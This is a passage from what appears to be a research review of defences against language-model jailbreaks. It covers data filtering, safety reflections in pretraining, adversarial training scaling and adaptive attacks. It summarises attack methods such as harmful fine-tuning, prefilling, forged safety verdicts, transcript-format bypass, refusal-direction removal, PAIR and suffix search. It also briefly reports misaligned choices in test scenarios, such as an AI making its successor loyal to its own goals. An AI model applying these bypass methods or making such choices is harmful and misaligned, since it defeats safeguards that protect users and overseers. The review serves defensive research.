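O'Brien and colleagues removed much less than "everything harmful" and measured something else. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of pretraining data, then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The stronger of their two filters used no classifier and removed every document the term list flagged, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the midtraining documents.

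They then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a relatively harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. Models can often guess the right option without knowing the subject, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no apparent loss on subjects outside biology.

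The main comparison was with *circuit breaking*, a post-training method that teaches a model to scramble its internal activations when it processes text on a forbidden subject. The two defences performed about equally well against ordinary questions but very differently against attackers who changed the model's weights.

In the strongest test, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about the forbidden subject, over about 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models resisted this attack better than models with circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it had no effect on what the filtered models knew about the subject, because they had no hidden knowledge to uncover.

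The test used more fine-tuning than any earlier study of such safeguards, but it took only about 17 hours on two processors, and its 305 million tokens were about 1/1,800 of the number used in the original training. The test ended at 10,000 steps, so nobody knows how much more fine-tuning an attacker would need. Filtering means an attacker has to teach the model the subject, which someone with enough of the right documents could presumably do.

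Circuit breaking gave more protection than filtering against a few-shot attack, in which the prompt contained 16 example questions with answers. Filtering did better on average against gradient search. An attack that altered the model's internal activations worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions but not on the harder version, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it made the models better at guessing. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave more resistance to the few-shot and activation attacks than either did alone.

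Filtering's clearest weakness appeared when the prompt supplied the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and included the relevant abstract with each one. The filtered models answered well. Models with circuit breaking usually didn't, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this may matter less than it seems, because a person who can find the right paper can also read it. But a model still saves time and reduces the expertise needed when the work involves combining many papers that its user doesn't understand.

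They also tried a third option, replacing the truth with falsehoods. They had a language model write incorrect versions of the dangerous documents and added these to midtraining. The filtered models didn't become reliably harder to attack, and further training on the false documents often raised their scores on the benchmark. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that biology-sounding text, even when false, made the models better at guessing. The method may also have failed because the falsehoods were written one document at a time and didn't add up to a consistent set of beliefs.

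### Why ignorance and refusal stop different attackers

Separating willingness from knowledge makes these findings easier to reconcile. Maini and colleagues measured whether a model would help with harmful requests in general. Many such requests, like one for an abusive message, need no rare knowledge, so a model can still comply after the worst documents are taken out of the corpus. Removing them may only take away examples that would have helped the model recognise the request as harmful. O'Brien and colleagues measured whether a model knew certain specialised facts, and removing the source of those facts is an effective way to keep a model from learning them.

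The distinction also affects how a jailbreak should be scored. A filtered model may agree to help and then give a confident, wrong answer, which a judge that checks only for compliance would count as a success. Repeated attempts can find the rare response in which a model fails to refuse, but they are less useful when the model doesn't know the facts, because they produce only guesses and an attacker without expertise can't tell which are right.

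| What the attacker does | Model that lacks the knowledge | Model that has learned to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Disguises or repeats the request | Still doesn't know the facts | May eventually comply |
| Puts the facts in the prompt | Can use them | May still refuse |
| Fine-tunes the weights on harmless text | Stays ignorant | Complies more often, but less so if pretraining included refusals |
| Fine-tunes the weights on the dangerous subject | Resists for at least 10,000 steps | Maini and Sam didn't test this |
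| Asks for harm that needs no special knowledge | Has no protection | May refuse |

The first and last rows of the table follow from the argument above rather than from a direct experiment. If they are right, filtering suits narrow subjects whose facts are hard to find elsewhere, and explanation suits the much larger range of requests that any fluent writer could fulfil. A developer could combine the two by removing detailed virology and keeping rewritten text about fraud or racism.

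Access to the weights also matters. A company that keeps them to itself can block searches and watch for suspicious prompts, which addresses some of the risks that filtering leaves. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could also give trusted researchers a version connected to a database of the removed material. The developer loses this control after an open release, so a protection that survives fine-tuning is worth more.

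### Small models and a short list of attacks

The best of the timing models solved only 7.4% of the school maths problems it was tested on, so it is hard to know how far its refusals generalise to a system that can plan a task over several days. Larger models can decode more disguised requests, but they may also be better at working out from an explanation why a new request is harmful. Tests on a 1.7-billion-parameter model can't show which of these opposing effects is stronger. Larger models might also reconstruct a filtered subject from the remaining text. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) raises this concern and proposes inserting short reflections on safety into the pretraining text instead of only cleaning it.

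The evidence on attacks is also incomplete. The experiments on rewritten text used plain requests, one gradient search and fine-tuning on harmless data. They didn't include repeated sampling, prompts rewritten by a second model, or multi-turn conversations, even though these need no access to the weights. Each attack was also run at only one strength, so we can't tell how much more effort an attacker would need against any of the pretraining treatments. O'Brien and colleagues came closest to measuring this by following their models through thousands of fine-tuning steps, but those models never had chat training, so their results don't show how filtering and refusals would work together in a finished assistant.

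Developers have published little about what they filter. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading companies mentioned removing harmful text from pretraining data, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how well it worked. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is more specific. Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, about 40 times as many as in the timing experiment. Reflection AI removed duplicate text, sexual and other "not safe for work" content, and personal data. It plans to add filters for individual harms in future models.

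Beam's filters therefore don't closely resemble either approach. Removing personal data protects the people it describes, but it doesn't keep a model from learning about weapons or teach it why to refuse. For refusals, Reflection AI relied on post-training, in which it repeatedly attacked the model and added the successful attacks to the training data. It reports that Beam declined or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Anyone can download the weights and fine-tune them. In the small models, refusals learned only in post-training held up worst after fine-tuning.

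## Does teaching values during pretraining stop harder attacks?

The experiments on filtering and rewriting harmful text included few attacks that search for a better prompt. Two other pretraining studies from 2026 tried more kinds of attack. Both insert judgements into the pretraining text, in the hope that a model trained to make judgements from the start will be harder to jailbreak.

### A persona that comments on what it reads

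Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, start from the theory that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many *personas*. A persona is whatever stays the same across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. On this theory, post-training assembles the assistant from personas the model already knows, and some of those have values nobody would choose for an assistant. The method adds one well-defined persona to the pretraining text, so that post-training has something better to draw on:

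1. A classifier scores each document for harm from 0 to 5. Minder and colleagues select every document that scores 3 or more, plus an equal amount of lower-scoring text. Together these make up about 10% of all documents.
2. A language model reads each selected document up to a random point, along with a written constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, harm and personal autonomy. It then writes a short first-person reflection on the passage and cites the articles that apply.
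3. The reflection goes into the document at that point, after a special marker for the assistant. The model learns to predict both the document and the reflection, but it can't use the reflection to predict the rest of the document.
4. Post-training uses 300,000 conversations whose answers come from the same language model, following the same constitution. Each answer begins with the same marker. Minder and colleagues call this step *persona binding*, because it ties the assistant to the persona from pretraining.

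The reflections average 53 tokens and add about 0.55% to the training text, but writing them took about 13,000 GPU-hours, roughly twice the 6,300 needed to pretrain one of the models. As with rewritten text, this would be a smaller share of the total compute for a larger model.

The main experiment compared five models with 3 billion parameters, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary text, and another on the same text without the documents classified as harmful. The other three were trained on text with reflections added only in the initial stage, only in midtraining, or in both. The first two of these were trained on the same reflections, and the third was trained on each of them twice. All five models then had identical post-training.

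The filtered model is a weak test of filtering, because the classifier flagged a lot of harmless text. When a stronger model checked 975 documents that the classifier had given the worst score, it agreed with that score for 2.7% of them and judged 61% harmless.

### Eight attacks on the finished assistants

Minder and colleagues attacked each assistant in eight ways. Six of the benchmarks are static and two are adaptive.

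| Benchmark | Type of attack | Prompts or requests | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Static: plain harmful requests | 520 | Any of 5 responses |
| StrongREJECT | Static: plain harmful requests | 313 | Any of 5 responses |
| FORTRESS | Static: adversarial prompts written in advance | 500 | Any of 5 responses |
| PAP | Static: persuasive rewording | 50 | Any of 5 responses |
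| DAN | Static: role-play templates | 1,600 | Any of 5 responses |
| JailbreakBench | Static: attacks prepared on another model, plus plain requests | 600 | Any of 5 responses |
| PEZ | Adaptive: gradient search for a suffix | 159 | Any of 5 responses |
| PAIR | Adaptive: rewriting by a second model | 100 | Any of 12 rewritten prompts |

All three persona models had a lower average attack success rate (ASR) than the two models without reflections. A graph in the appendix shows the results for each attack. Averaged over the five models, AdvBench and DAN each succeeded less than 1% of the time, compared with 45% for PAIR. According to Minder and colleagues, the persona helped most against the strongest attacks, except for PAIR.

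Because the five models average less than 1% on AdvBench and DAN, the two without reflections must average less than 2.5%, so the protection gap is under 2.5 points. These attacks were so weak that even a model with no safety work in pretraining refused nearly everything, which left almost nothing to improve.

PAIR is more informative because the persona's advantage grew with the strength of the attack except for PAIR, which succeeded most often. A success rate of 45% is far below 100%, so a ceiling effect can't explain this. PEZ is also adaptive but isn't named as an exception, so adaptiveness may not be what made PAIR different. Unlike PEZ, PAIR writes fluent requests.

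PAIR's scoring also differs. For the other attacks, each model answered a fixed or optimised prompt five times, with some randomness. PAIR's attacking model, about ten times the size of its target, wrote 12 prompts per request, and the target answered each one once without randomness. PAIR's 45% is hard to compare with the other rates because PAIR made more attempts, and more varied ones. Comparing the five models with each other is still fair, since the same rule applied to all of them.

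Judge errors could still have hidden part of PAIR's gap. The judge's labels matched a stronger model's on 94.1% of 820 responses, but those responses came from four static benchmarks, not PAIR. If the judge wrongly passes more answers to fluent rewritten requests, the measured gap would be too small.

The average gap over all eight attacks also seems small. Minder and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, and the five average success rates ranged from 13.9% to 19.4%, so the largest possible gap was 5.5 points. If AdvBench, DAN and PAIR showed no gap, the gap on the other five attacks would average about nine points. At the larger scale, the advantage of an early start over ordinary pretraining was roughly the same.

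Post-training mattered more. When the smaller models learned from the datasets' original answers instead of answers in the persona's voice, average attack success rates rose to between 35.1% and 43.7%. For the 3-billion-parameter model with reflections in both stages, the rate rose from 12% to 39%. The persona's answers took about 160 GPU-hours to generate, a small fraction of what the pretraining reflections needed. They also improved the models without a pretraining persona, so persona binding can't explain all of the benefit.

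### An early start changed values more than refusals

Minder and colleagues measured values with 678 scenarios, each with four possible actions, only one of which follows the constitution. The model trained with reflections from the start chose that action in 66.7% of scenarios, compared with 55.2% for the model trained on ordinary text. Midtraining alone had very little effect.

They also tested the models on moral dilemmas that the training never targeted. In one, an AI finds fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must decide whether to report them or keep the drug available. Adding reflections early reduced the share of risky choices by about 18 percentage points compared with ordinary pretraining, but adding them only in midtraining didn't reduce it. The models given reflections early also ranked truthfulness and justice as their highest values, while the others ranked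 learning and creativity first.

Both models with reflections in midtraining resisted jailbreaks better than the one that had them only from the start. Midtraining was therefore enough for jailbreak robustness, even though an early start mattered for values. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent practice with reflections strengthens the refusals learned in post-training, but they didn't test this. The midtraining stage also took about three times as many training steps as the stage it replaced, so timing wasn't the only difference.

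The early model's advantage over ordinary pretraining on the values dilemmas also grew with scale, from 2 points for the smaller models to 18 for the larger ones, while the gain in jailbreak robustness barely changed. The larger models had more parameters and five times as much training text, so the comparison can't separate the effect of model size from that of more text. It also uses only one training run per model.

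One experiment gives more direct evidence that the assistant draws on what it learned in pretraining. The researchers removed every post-training example that cited certain articles of the constitution. Without those examples, the early model still cited the articles 21% as often as it did after full post-training, and the ordinary model never cited them.

Training on the values didn't protect the models' refusals from attackers who could change the weights or control the input format. Removing the refusal-associated direction from a model's internal activations broke the refusals of all five models. This attack takes little computation but requires access to the weights. Replacing the usual chat layout with a plain transcript also broke all five models' refusals, and it requires only control over the input format. The persona models lost the most jailbreak robustness in these tests, although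 the early ones kept their lead on values.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safety. After training on 60,000 examples from a chemistry education dataset, the success rate of plain harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and starting safety training early gave no clear protection. Maini and colleagues, by contrast, had found a gap of about 30 points after maths fine-tuning. Their pretraining text contained actual refusals, and their best model also used SafeBeam, so the different methods may explain the different results.

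On the smaller model, Minder and colleagues tested reflections that gave reasons for refusing. These improved its choices in the dilemmas but made it less robust to jailbreaks than the standard reflections did. The comparison didn't include further fine-tuning, where refusals in pretraining might have helped.

A company that controls the fine-tuning has an easy remedy. Mixing 3,000 safety examples from post-training into the chemistry data brought the success rate back to about 2% for every model. The share of safety examples in post-training also affected jailbreak robustness much more than teaching values during pretraining did.

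### A safety verdict after every passage

Pretraining can include safety judgements that don't express a whole set of values. *Beyond Safe Data* describes *safety reflection pretraining*, which splits each document into passages of up to about 100 words and uses a small classifier to label each one "safe" or "unsafe". An unsafe label includes a category, such as violence, and the text ends there. The aim is for the model to check its own writing and stop when it has produced something harmful. Post-training adds the same labels to the answers.

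The case for teaching this habit comes from an artificial medical world in which invented drugs cause invented outcomes. A statement counts as harmful there only if it starts from a bad outcome and names a drug that causes it. The researchers removed all such statements and trained a model with 135 million parameters on the rest. The model still answered 30.6% of harmful requests when the attacker supplied the start of its answer, because its training data still included statements of which outcomes the drugs cause, and it could reverse them.

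Removing every mention of a bad outcome nearly stopped the attack but cut accuracy on legitimate questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. With the labels, the attack succeeded 7.6% of the time and accuracy was 75.0%. In this small world, training only on safe text didn't make the model safe, and removing more text made it less useful.

The main experiment used 1.7-billion-parameter models pretrained on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. All the assistants in the main comparison refused nearly every plain harmful request, so the researchers turned to gradient search and to *prefilling*, in which the attacker writes the first few words of the model's answer. These are the success rates, as scored by a language model that checked for harmful compliance:

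| Where the model learned the labels | Gradient search, DirectHarm4 | Gradient search, AdvBench | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 21.2% | 35.7% | 64.2% |
| Pretraining only | 22.4% | 60.2% | 65.5% |
| Post-training only | 4.9% | 7.4% | 17.7% |
| Both stages | 2.9% | 1.6% | 7.5% |

Most of the improvement came from post-training. Teaching the labels in both stages lowered the success rate by a further 2.0, 5.9 and 10.2 points compared with post-training alone. The drop was largest for prefilling, which was also the most successful attack, so the added protection didn't shrink here against the attack that was harder to stop. But prefilling takes almost no more effort than a simple prompt, and it is only possible if the provider lets users write the start of an answer.

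Using labels only in pretraining didn't help against any of the three. This fits the persona experiment, where the pretraining work needed matching post-training to have its full effect. In both cases, a developer who paid only for the pretraining part would have got little benefit.

The models trained in both stages also caught more unsafe answers, 91.2% compared with 80.4% for models with post-training alone, though they wrongly flagged slightly more safe ones. When models with post-training alone failed under attack, it was more often because they had labelled harmful text as safe. The extra practice probably helped because pretraining text covers many more situations than post-training conversations.

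*Beyond Safe Data* also tried the same attacks on the safety-pretrained model released by Maini and colleagues, a test missing from the experiments on rewritten text. Prefilling succeeded 60.9% of the time, only slightly less than the 64.2% for an ordinary model. Gradient search succeeded more often than on the ordinary model with one set of requests and less often with the other. The comparison isn't controlled, since the released model had six times as much pretraining text and different post-training. Even so, the near-zero success rate of plain requests clearly didn't carry over to prefilling.

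The released model also refused 33.2% of harmless prompts in tests by Minder and colleagues, about twice the rate of their own models. After post-training with the persona's answers, that rate fell to 17.3%, but jailbreaks succeeded more often. Some of the released model's robustness to ordinary attacks may therefore have come from refusing too much.

### An attacker who knows about the verdicts

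An adaptive attacker could try to exploit the labels by writing a forged "safe" verdict at the start of the model's answer. The researchers tested this attack in the artificial medical world, comparing the forged verdict with a neutral opening word. They used a simple version of the world, where drugs cause outcomes directly, and a harder one with an intermediate step.

| Attack | ASR, labels in post-training only | ASR, labels in both stages | Protection gap |
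|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral word, simple world | 25.6% | 3.6% | 22.0 points |
| Forged verdict, simple world | 44.2% | 7.6% | 36.6 points |
| Neutral word, harder world | 2.2% | 0.4% | 1.8 points |
| Forged verdict, harder world | 64.2% | 16.8% | 47.4 points |

Forging the verdict made the attack more successful on all the models and widened the gap between those with and without pretraining labels. But the relative protection from the labels weakened slightly. In the simple world, they made success about seven times less likely with the neutral word and six times less likely with the forged verdict. In the harder world, the figures were 5.5 and 3.8. The extra training still helped a lot against this attack, though these are tiny models in a world with one kind of harm, and an attacker could test many other openings.

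### When the attacker can keep fine-tuning

Fine-tuning comes closer to testing what happens as attackers put in more effort. In *Beyond Safe Data*, the attacker uploads training data to a provider that controls the model. The provider adds a few dozen examples from its own post-training data and starts every answer with the marker that introduces a verdict.

After fine-tuning on school maths problems, the models with labels stayed robust whether they had learned the labels in both pretraining and post-training or only in post-training. They differed when the attacker fine-tuned them on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. As this fine-tuning continued, the model that had learned the labels only in post-training soon stopped using them, while the attack success rate stayed low on the model that had learned them in both stages. The success rate on an ordinary model rose above 75%.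 In this case, the benefit of teaching the labels in pretraining grew as the attacker put in more effort.

The attack was still fairly small. The harmful dataset has 330 examples, so more fine-tuning meant more passes over the same data. A few dozen added safety examples make up a noticeable share of a dataset that size, but they would be a much smaller share if an attacker uploaded 100,000 examples and the provider didn't add more.

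The protection also depended heavily on the provider using the added examples and the marker. Without them, attack success after harmful fine-tuning was 79.5% instead of 7.0%, and after harmless fine-tuning it was 20.8% instead of zero. Someone who downloads an open model can leave out both safeguards, so labels in pretraining offer little protection against determined fine-tuning of open weights.

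Apart from these fine-tuning runs, the tests vary the kind of attack more than its budget. Minder and colleagues fixed the budget at five responses for most attacks, 12 prompts for PAIR, and 100 steps from each of 16 starting points for PEZ. PAIR's higher success rate doesn't isolate the effect of a larger budget, because PAIR also writes prompts differently from the other attacks. Measuring the cost multiplier would require running each attack on the same models with, say, 5, 50 and 500 attempts.

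### Better choices when nobody is attacking

In *Alignment Pretraining*, a third pretraining study but not one about jailbreaks, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model behaves worse because its training data contains so much text about AI systems behaving badly. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. In one version, about 1% of the text was synthetic articles, stories and other documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and acts well.

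The test consists of 4,174 scenarios, each with two options. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. Before any post-training, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, and the model trained on the added documents chose it 9% of the time. On scenarios that none of the documents had been written for, the rates were 40% and 6%. Removing most discussion of AI from the corpus lowered the rates less, to 31% and 22% respectively.

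These scores measure a model's own choices, not its resistance to attackers, because nobody in the scenarios rewrites a prompt or tries again after a refusal. A model could reliably decline to deceive its developers and still help a persistent user write a fraudulent email.

The improvement lasted through post-training. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary assistant chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on the added documents. But the added documents didn't prevent *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Adding the documents also lowered average scores on seven capability tests by 2 to 4 points.

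Tice and colleagues' results on timing conflict with those of Minder and colleagues. Adding the good examples throughout training gave a misalignment rate of 13.2% after post-training. Adding them only in the last 1% of base-model training used about a tenth as much synthetic text and gave a rate of 15.2%. Minder and colleagues found that adding reflections late had no effect on values. One likely reason for the difference is that the documents used by Tice and colleagues closely match the test, with thousands of them written around each scenario in the larger of the two sets. A model has to generalise much further from reflections on ordinary web pages before they affect how it responds to a dilemma about an AI. Models may be able to learn specific examples of good conduct late in training but need longer to learn broader principles.

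Training on the reverse examples, documents about AI systems behaving badly, raised the base model's rate from 45% to 51%, but after post-training this model unexpectedly did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training. This resembles the argument for keeping harmful text in the corpus, but again no one tested the result against an attacker.

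## Does training on attacks keep pace with a stronger attacker?

*Adversarial training* means training a model on attacks against it, each paired with the correct response. It holds up much better when attackers put more computation into the same kind of attack than when they switch to a different kind.

### The training loop

Formally, adversarial training looks for the model weights θ that give the lowest average loss when an attacker has made every example as hard as possible:

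min over θ of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over δ of *L*(θ; *x* + δ, *y*) ].

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is the correct response, δ is a change the attacker may make, and the loss *L* measures how far the model is from giving *y*. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for text, so developers search for changes and use the one with the highest loss.

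Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, used this loop:

1. Start with a model that can already do the task, 20,000 ordinary examples, and an empty pool for attacked examples.
2. Attack 200 of the ordinary examples, searching for text that fools the current version of the model, and add the results to the pool.
3. Draw 1,000 examples, with up to 800 from the pool and the rest from the ordinary set.
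4. Train the model on these, with the correct answer for each.
5. Save a copy for testing, then return to step 2 with a slightly stronger attack.

Once the pool holds more than 800 examples, sampling from it favours recent attacks and those that still work well. The attack has to get stronger because a search of fixed strength soon finds hardly any failures. In the main experiments, the number of gradient search steps rose from 8 in the first rounds to 64 in the last.

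### Five rounds of training, and what more attack computation did

Most of the experiments used classifiers, which choose between two labels, so no judge had to interpret the answers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of examples that the model labels correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. Howe and colleagues used ten Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion.

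The six classification tasks were to detect spam, tell whether a film review is positive, pick the more helpful of two conversations, pick the more harmless one, check whether two passwords match, and say which of two words is longer. In a seventh task, Qwen2.5 chat models responded to harmful requests and GPT-4o judged the responses. Howe and colleagues attacked these chat models but trained only classifiers on attacks.

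They used three attacks that each add text to the end of the prompt. The first tries random tokens until something works. The second is the gradient search described earlier. The third, called BEAST, builds a suffix one token at a time and keeps the seven most promising versions at each step.

Without adversarial training, larger classifiers weren't reliably safer. On film reviews, gradient search fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, the attack succeeded more often as the models grew from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters.

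On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Those five rounds add only 1,000 attacked examples to the pool. Further rounds consistently brought the rate below 5% for models of all sizes, and accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved.

But these rates apply to an attack of fixed strength. When Howe and colleagues gave the attack more computation, its success rate rose smoothly, both before and after adversarial training. They summarise each curve with the formula

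ρ / (1 − ρ) = *B*κᵃ,

where ρ is the attack success rate, κ is the attacker's computation, and *B* and *a* are fitted to the data. The left side is the odds of success. If *a* is 1, doubling the computation doubles the odds, so a 10% success rate becomes about 18%. The formula has no plateau at which further computation stops helping.

On the spam task, an attack that used 0.0001% of a Pythia model's pretraining computation on each email succeeded half the time before adversarial training. Adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining computation cut the success rate to under 10%. The developer does this training only once, and it takes as much computation as attacking ten emails.

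### What the attack-defence slope means

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needs per example to reach a 2% success rate, and plotted it against the computation already spent on adversarial training. The defender's total includes the search for attacks as well as the training itself. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the results for each model roughly follow a straight line. If its slope is *s*, then

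*A* = *C* × *D*ˢ,

where *D* is the defender's computation, *A* is the attacker's, and *C* is a constant.

Now suppose both sides multiply their budgets by *k*. The attacker then has *k* times as much computation as before, but needs *k*ˢ times as much to keep the success rate at 2%. The success rate therefore rises if *s* is below 1, falls if *s* is above 1, and stays at 2% if *s* is exactly 1.

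Howe and colleagues found slopes below 1 for every model size they studied. With a slope of 0.5, a defender who quadruples the training budget only doubles the budget an attacker needs. An attacker who started with just enough and also quadruples their budget then has twice what they need.

Adversarial training still works at any positive slope, because the cost multiplier from increasing the training budget *k* times is *k*ˢ, which is greater than 1. But doubling the attacker's burden takes more than twice the defender's effort, or four times the effort when the slope is 0.5.

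The graph also doesn't show whether the attacker or the defender uses more computation in total. It compares all the computation used for training with the computation used to attack a single input, and at a 2% success rate an attacker would have to try about 50 inputs to expect one success. A company can spread its training computation over millions of users, but an attacker whose prompt works on many inputs can also spread the computation used to find it. Howe and colleagues optimised each attack for one example, so their figures don't cover such reuse.

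### Whether larger models could reverse the advantage

Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually gain the advantage. The slope is below 1 for each model, but as models get larger, the line shifts towards the region where attacks take a lot of computation and defence takes little. A developer who keeps moving to larger models and training them adversarially might therefore make attacks take more computation than defence.

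Part of this shift could arise simply because larger models use more computation. Suppose a model twice as large needs the same number of training rounds and breaks after the same number of search steps. Each round and each step takes twice as much computation, so both budgets double and their ratio stays the same. Every point on the graph moves diagonally, and because the line is flatter than the diagonal, the new line lies above the old one. This would look like progress for the defender even though neither side had gained anything.

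Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach the same robustness, but each round took more computation, and so did the training as a whole. Before adversarial training, larger Pythia models also took more search steps to break, while Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number. Canale's reanalysis of the Pythia data also found that defence takes less computation relative to pretraining as models grow.

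The prediction is still an extrapolation. The largest model trained on attacks had 11.6 billion parameters and went through only five rounds, so its trend line is based on few checkpoints. Howe and colleagues tested each checkpoint on 500 examples, and a 2% success rate is about ten successes, so individual points can shift by chance. The argument also depends on the trend continuing well beyond the sizes they tested and holding for chat models, which can fail in many more ways than a spam filter. Larger models are also more attractive targets, because a jailbreak gives the attacker access to more capability.

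The defender's method could improve too. Howe and colleagues point out that finding training examples by gradient search takes a lot of computation, and that methods which alter the model's internal representations directly take less. A more efficient search might produce a better slope, but they didn't test this.

### Changing the attack after training

Howe and colleagues also tested the trained classifiers against attacks that differed from those in training.

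| Attack in training | Attack in testing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search, up to 64 steps | Gradient search, 128 steps | Protection carried over at every size |
| Gradient search | BEAST, a weaker attack | Protection carried over at every size |
| Random tokens | Gradient search | Small models fell from above 95% ASR to below 75%; larger ones benefited less |
| Gradient search at the end of the prompt | The same search, 90% of the way through | Larger models kept most of their protection; smaller ones improved slowly or levelled off |
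| Gradient search at the end of the prompt | The same search, at the start | No size was reliably protected |

Training on the strong attack also protected models against the weaker one, roughly in proportion to how much it protected them against the strong one. Training on the weak attack helped much less against the strong one. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models can learn from random suffixes to treat odd text at the end of a prompt as a warning sign, which helps when the attack success rate is near 100%. Larger models, which start from a lower rate, seem to need examples from a more sophisticated attack. If so, a developer who needs protection against a search-based attack can't save much computation by training on random text instead.

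The last row of the table is the most worrying for developers. The attacker used the same method and the same kind of text, but put the text at the start of the prompt instead of the end. Adversarial training had been very effective against attacks at the end, but no model size reliably transferred that robustness to attacks at the start. Howe and colleagues ran this test with only one random seed, because searching at the start of a prompt takes much more computation. The extra computation also burdens the attacker, but it results from how models process text, not from the training.

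Larger models generalised better to the small change in position. Howe and colleagues suggest that even larger models might also cope with the large change, though this is again an extrapolation. The attack-defence slope was worse for the defender when the attack or its position changed, so the main result, a slope below 1, comes from conditions fairly favourable to adversarial training. McGuire's students had a similar problem with new arguments.

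Putting text in every position during training would probably fix this particular weakness, but the developer would have to know about it beforehand.

### What happens when attackers study the defence

In the tests so far, the attacker didn't change methods to suit the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose an attack for each of 12 published defences and adjusted it until it worked. They used gradient search, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model rewrites promising prompts, and a competition with more than 500 human participants.

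These attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Some of the defences target jailbreaks, and others target *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads for a user. The group checked all the successful attacks by hand, so judge errors don't explain the result.

The defences used special instructions in the prompt, extra training, separate filters, or hidden checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Three of the defences relied on extra training. One, designed against prompt injection, had an attack success rate of 2% on a fixed set of attacks and 96% against the adaptive search. Another, circuit breaking, failed on every HarmBench request when the attacker was trained by reinforcement learning.

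Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks, or on weak ones, doesn't generalise. They say meaningful robustness has come only from searching for new attacks during training, and only against the kinds of attack included in the search. This conclusion draws on research with image classifiers, but Howe and colleagues' results for text fit it well. Their training searched for new attacks in each round and protected models against stronger versions of the same search, but not against attack text at the start of the prompt.

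Another weakness of fixed sets is that different models fail on different prompts. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) built 150 small models from 25 mixtures of pretraining data, using different random seeds for pretraining and post-training. They measured how often each model failed to refuse each prompt and compared the patterns. The correlation between two models from the same pretraining run was 0.984. Using a new pretraining seed with the same data lowered the correlation to 0.811, and using different data lowered it only slightly further, to 0.779.

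Among pairs of models that differed only in their post-training seed, 67% shared the same best attack template out of 91, compared with 27% of pairs that differed in their pretraining seed. A developer who repeats post-training on the same base model can therefore probably reuse many old attacks, but one who pretrains a new model should search again, even with the same recipe. An attacker's best template may also no longer be the best once the new model comes out. These models had at most one billion parameters, and larger ones may be more alike.

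### The case for making attacks more expensive

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence works at all, so they assumed a well-resourced attacker, as is usual in computer security, and didn't try to measure how much effort their attacks took. In their view, a defence that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours shouldn't count as secure. Their results therefore can't show whether any of the 12 defences doubled the effort an attacker needs or multiplied it by two hundred.

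Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should focus on this multiplier. Real attackers have limited budgets and choose attacks that are worth the expense, so defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive for them, even if perfect robustness is impossible. Suppose an attack costs *c*, succeeds with probability *p*, and is worth *V* to the attacker if it succeeds. It pays off only if *pV* is greater than *c*. Training that multiplies the cost by *m* deters attackers for whom *pV* is between *c* and *mc*, but not those for whom it is higher.

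Making attacks take much more work can prevent a lot of ordinary misuse but still fail in the cases that worry governments most. Many people who want help with a petty fraud would presumably give up if it took a day's work, because they have other ways to make money. Someone determined to build a weapon may value success so highly that even a hundredfold increase in effort wouldn't deter them.

The argument also depends on the easiest attack, since attackers can choose. After Tulu 3's post-training, gradient search took 8.5 times as much effort, but ready-made disguises were the easiest of the three attacks both before and after, so the minimum effort rose only 2.8 times. Disguises were also the easiest attack on Qwen3-4B, where the extra safety training raised the minimum effort by only about 16%. Developers who want to deter attackers should therefore focus on defending against whichever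 attack is currently easiest.

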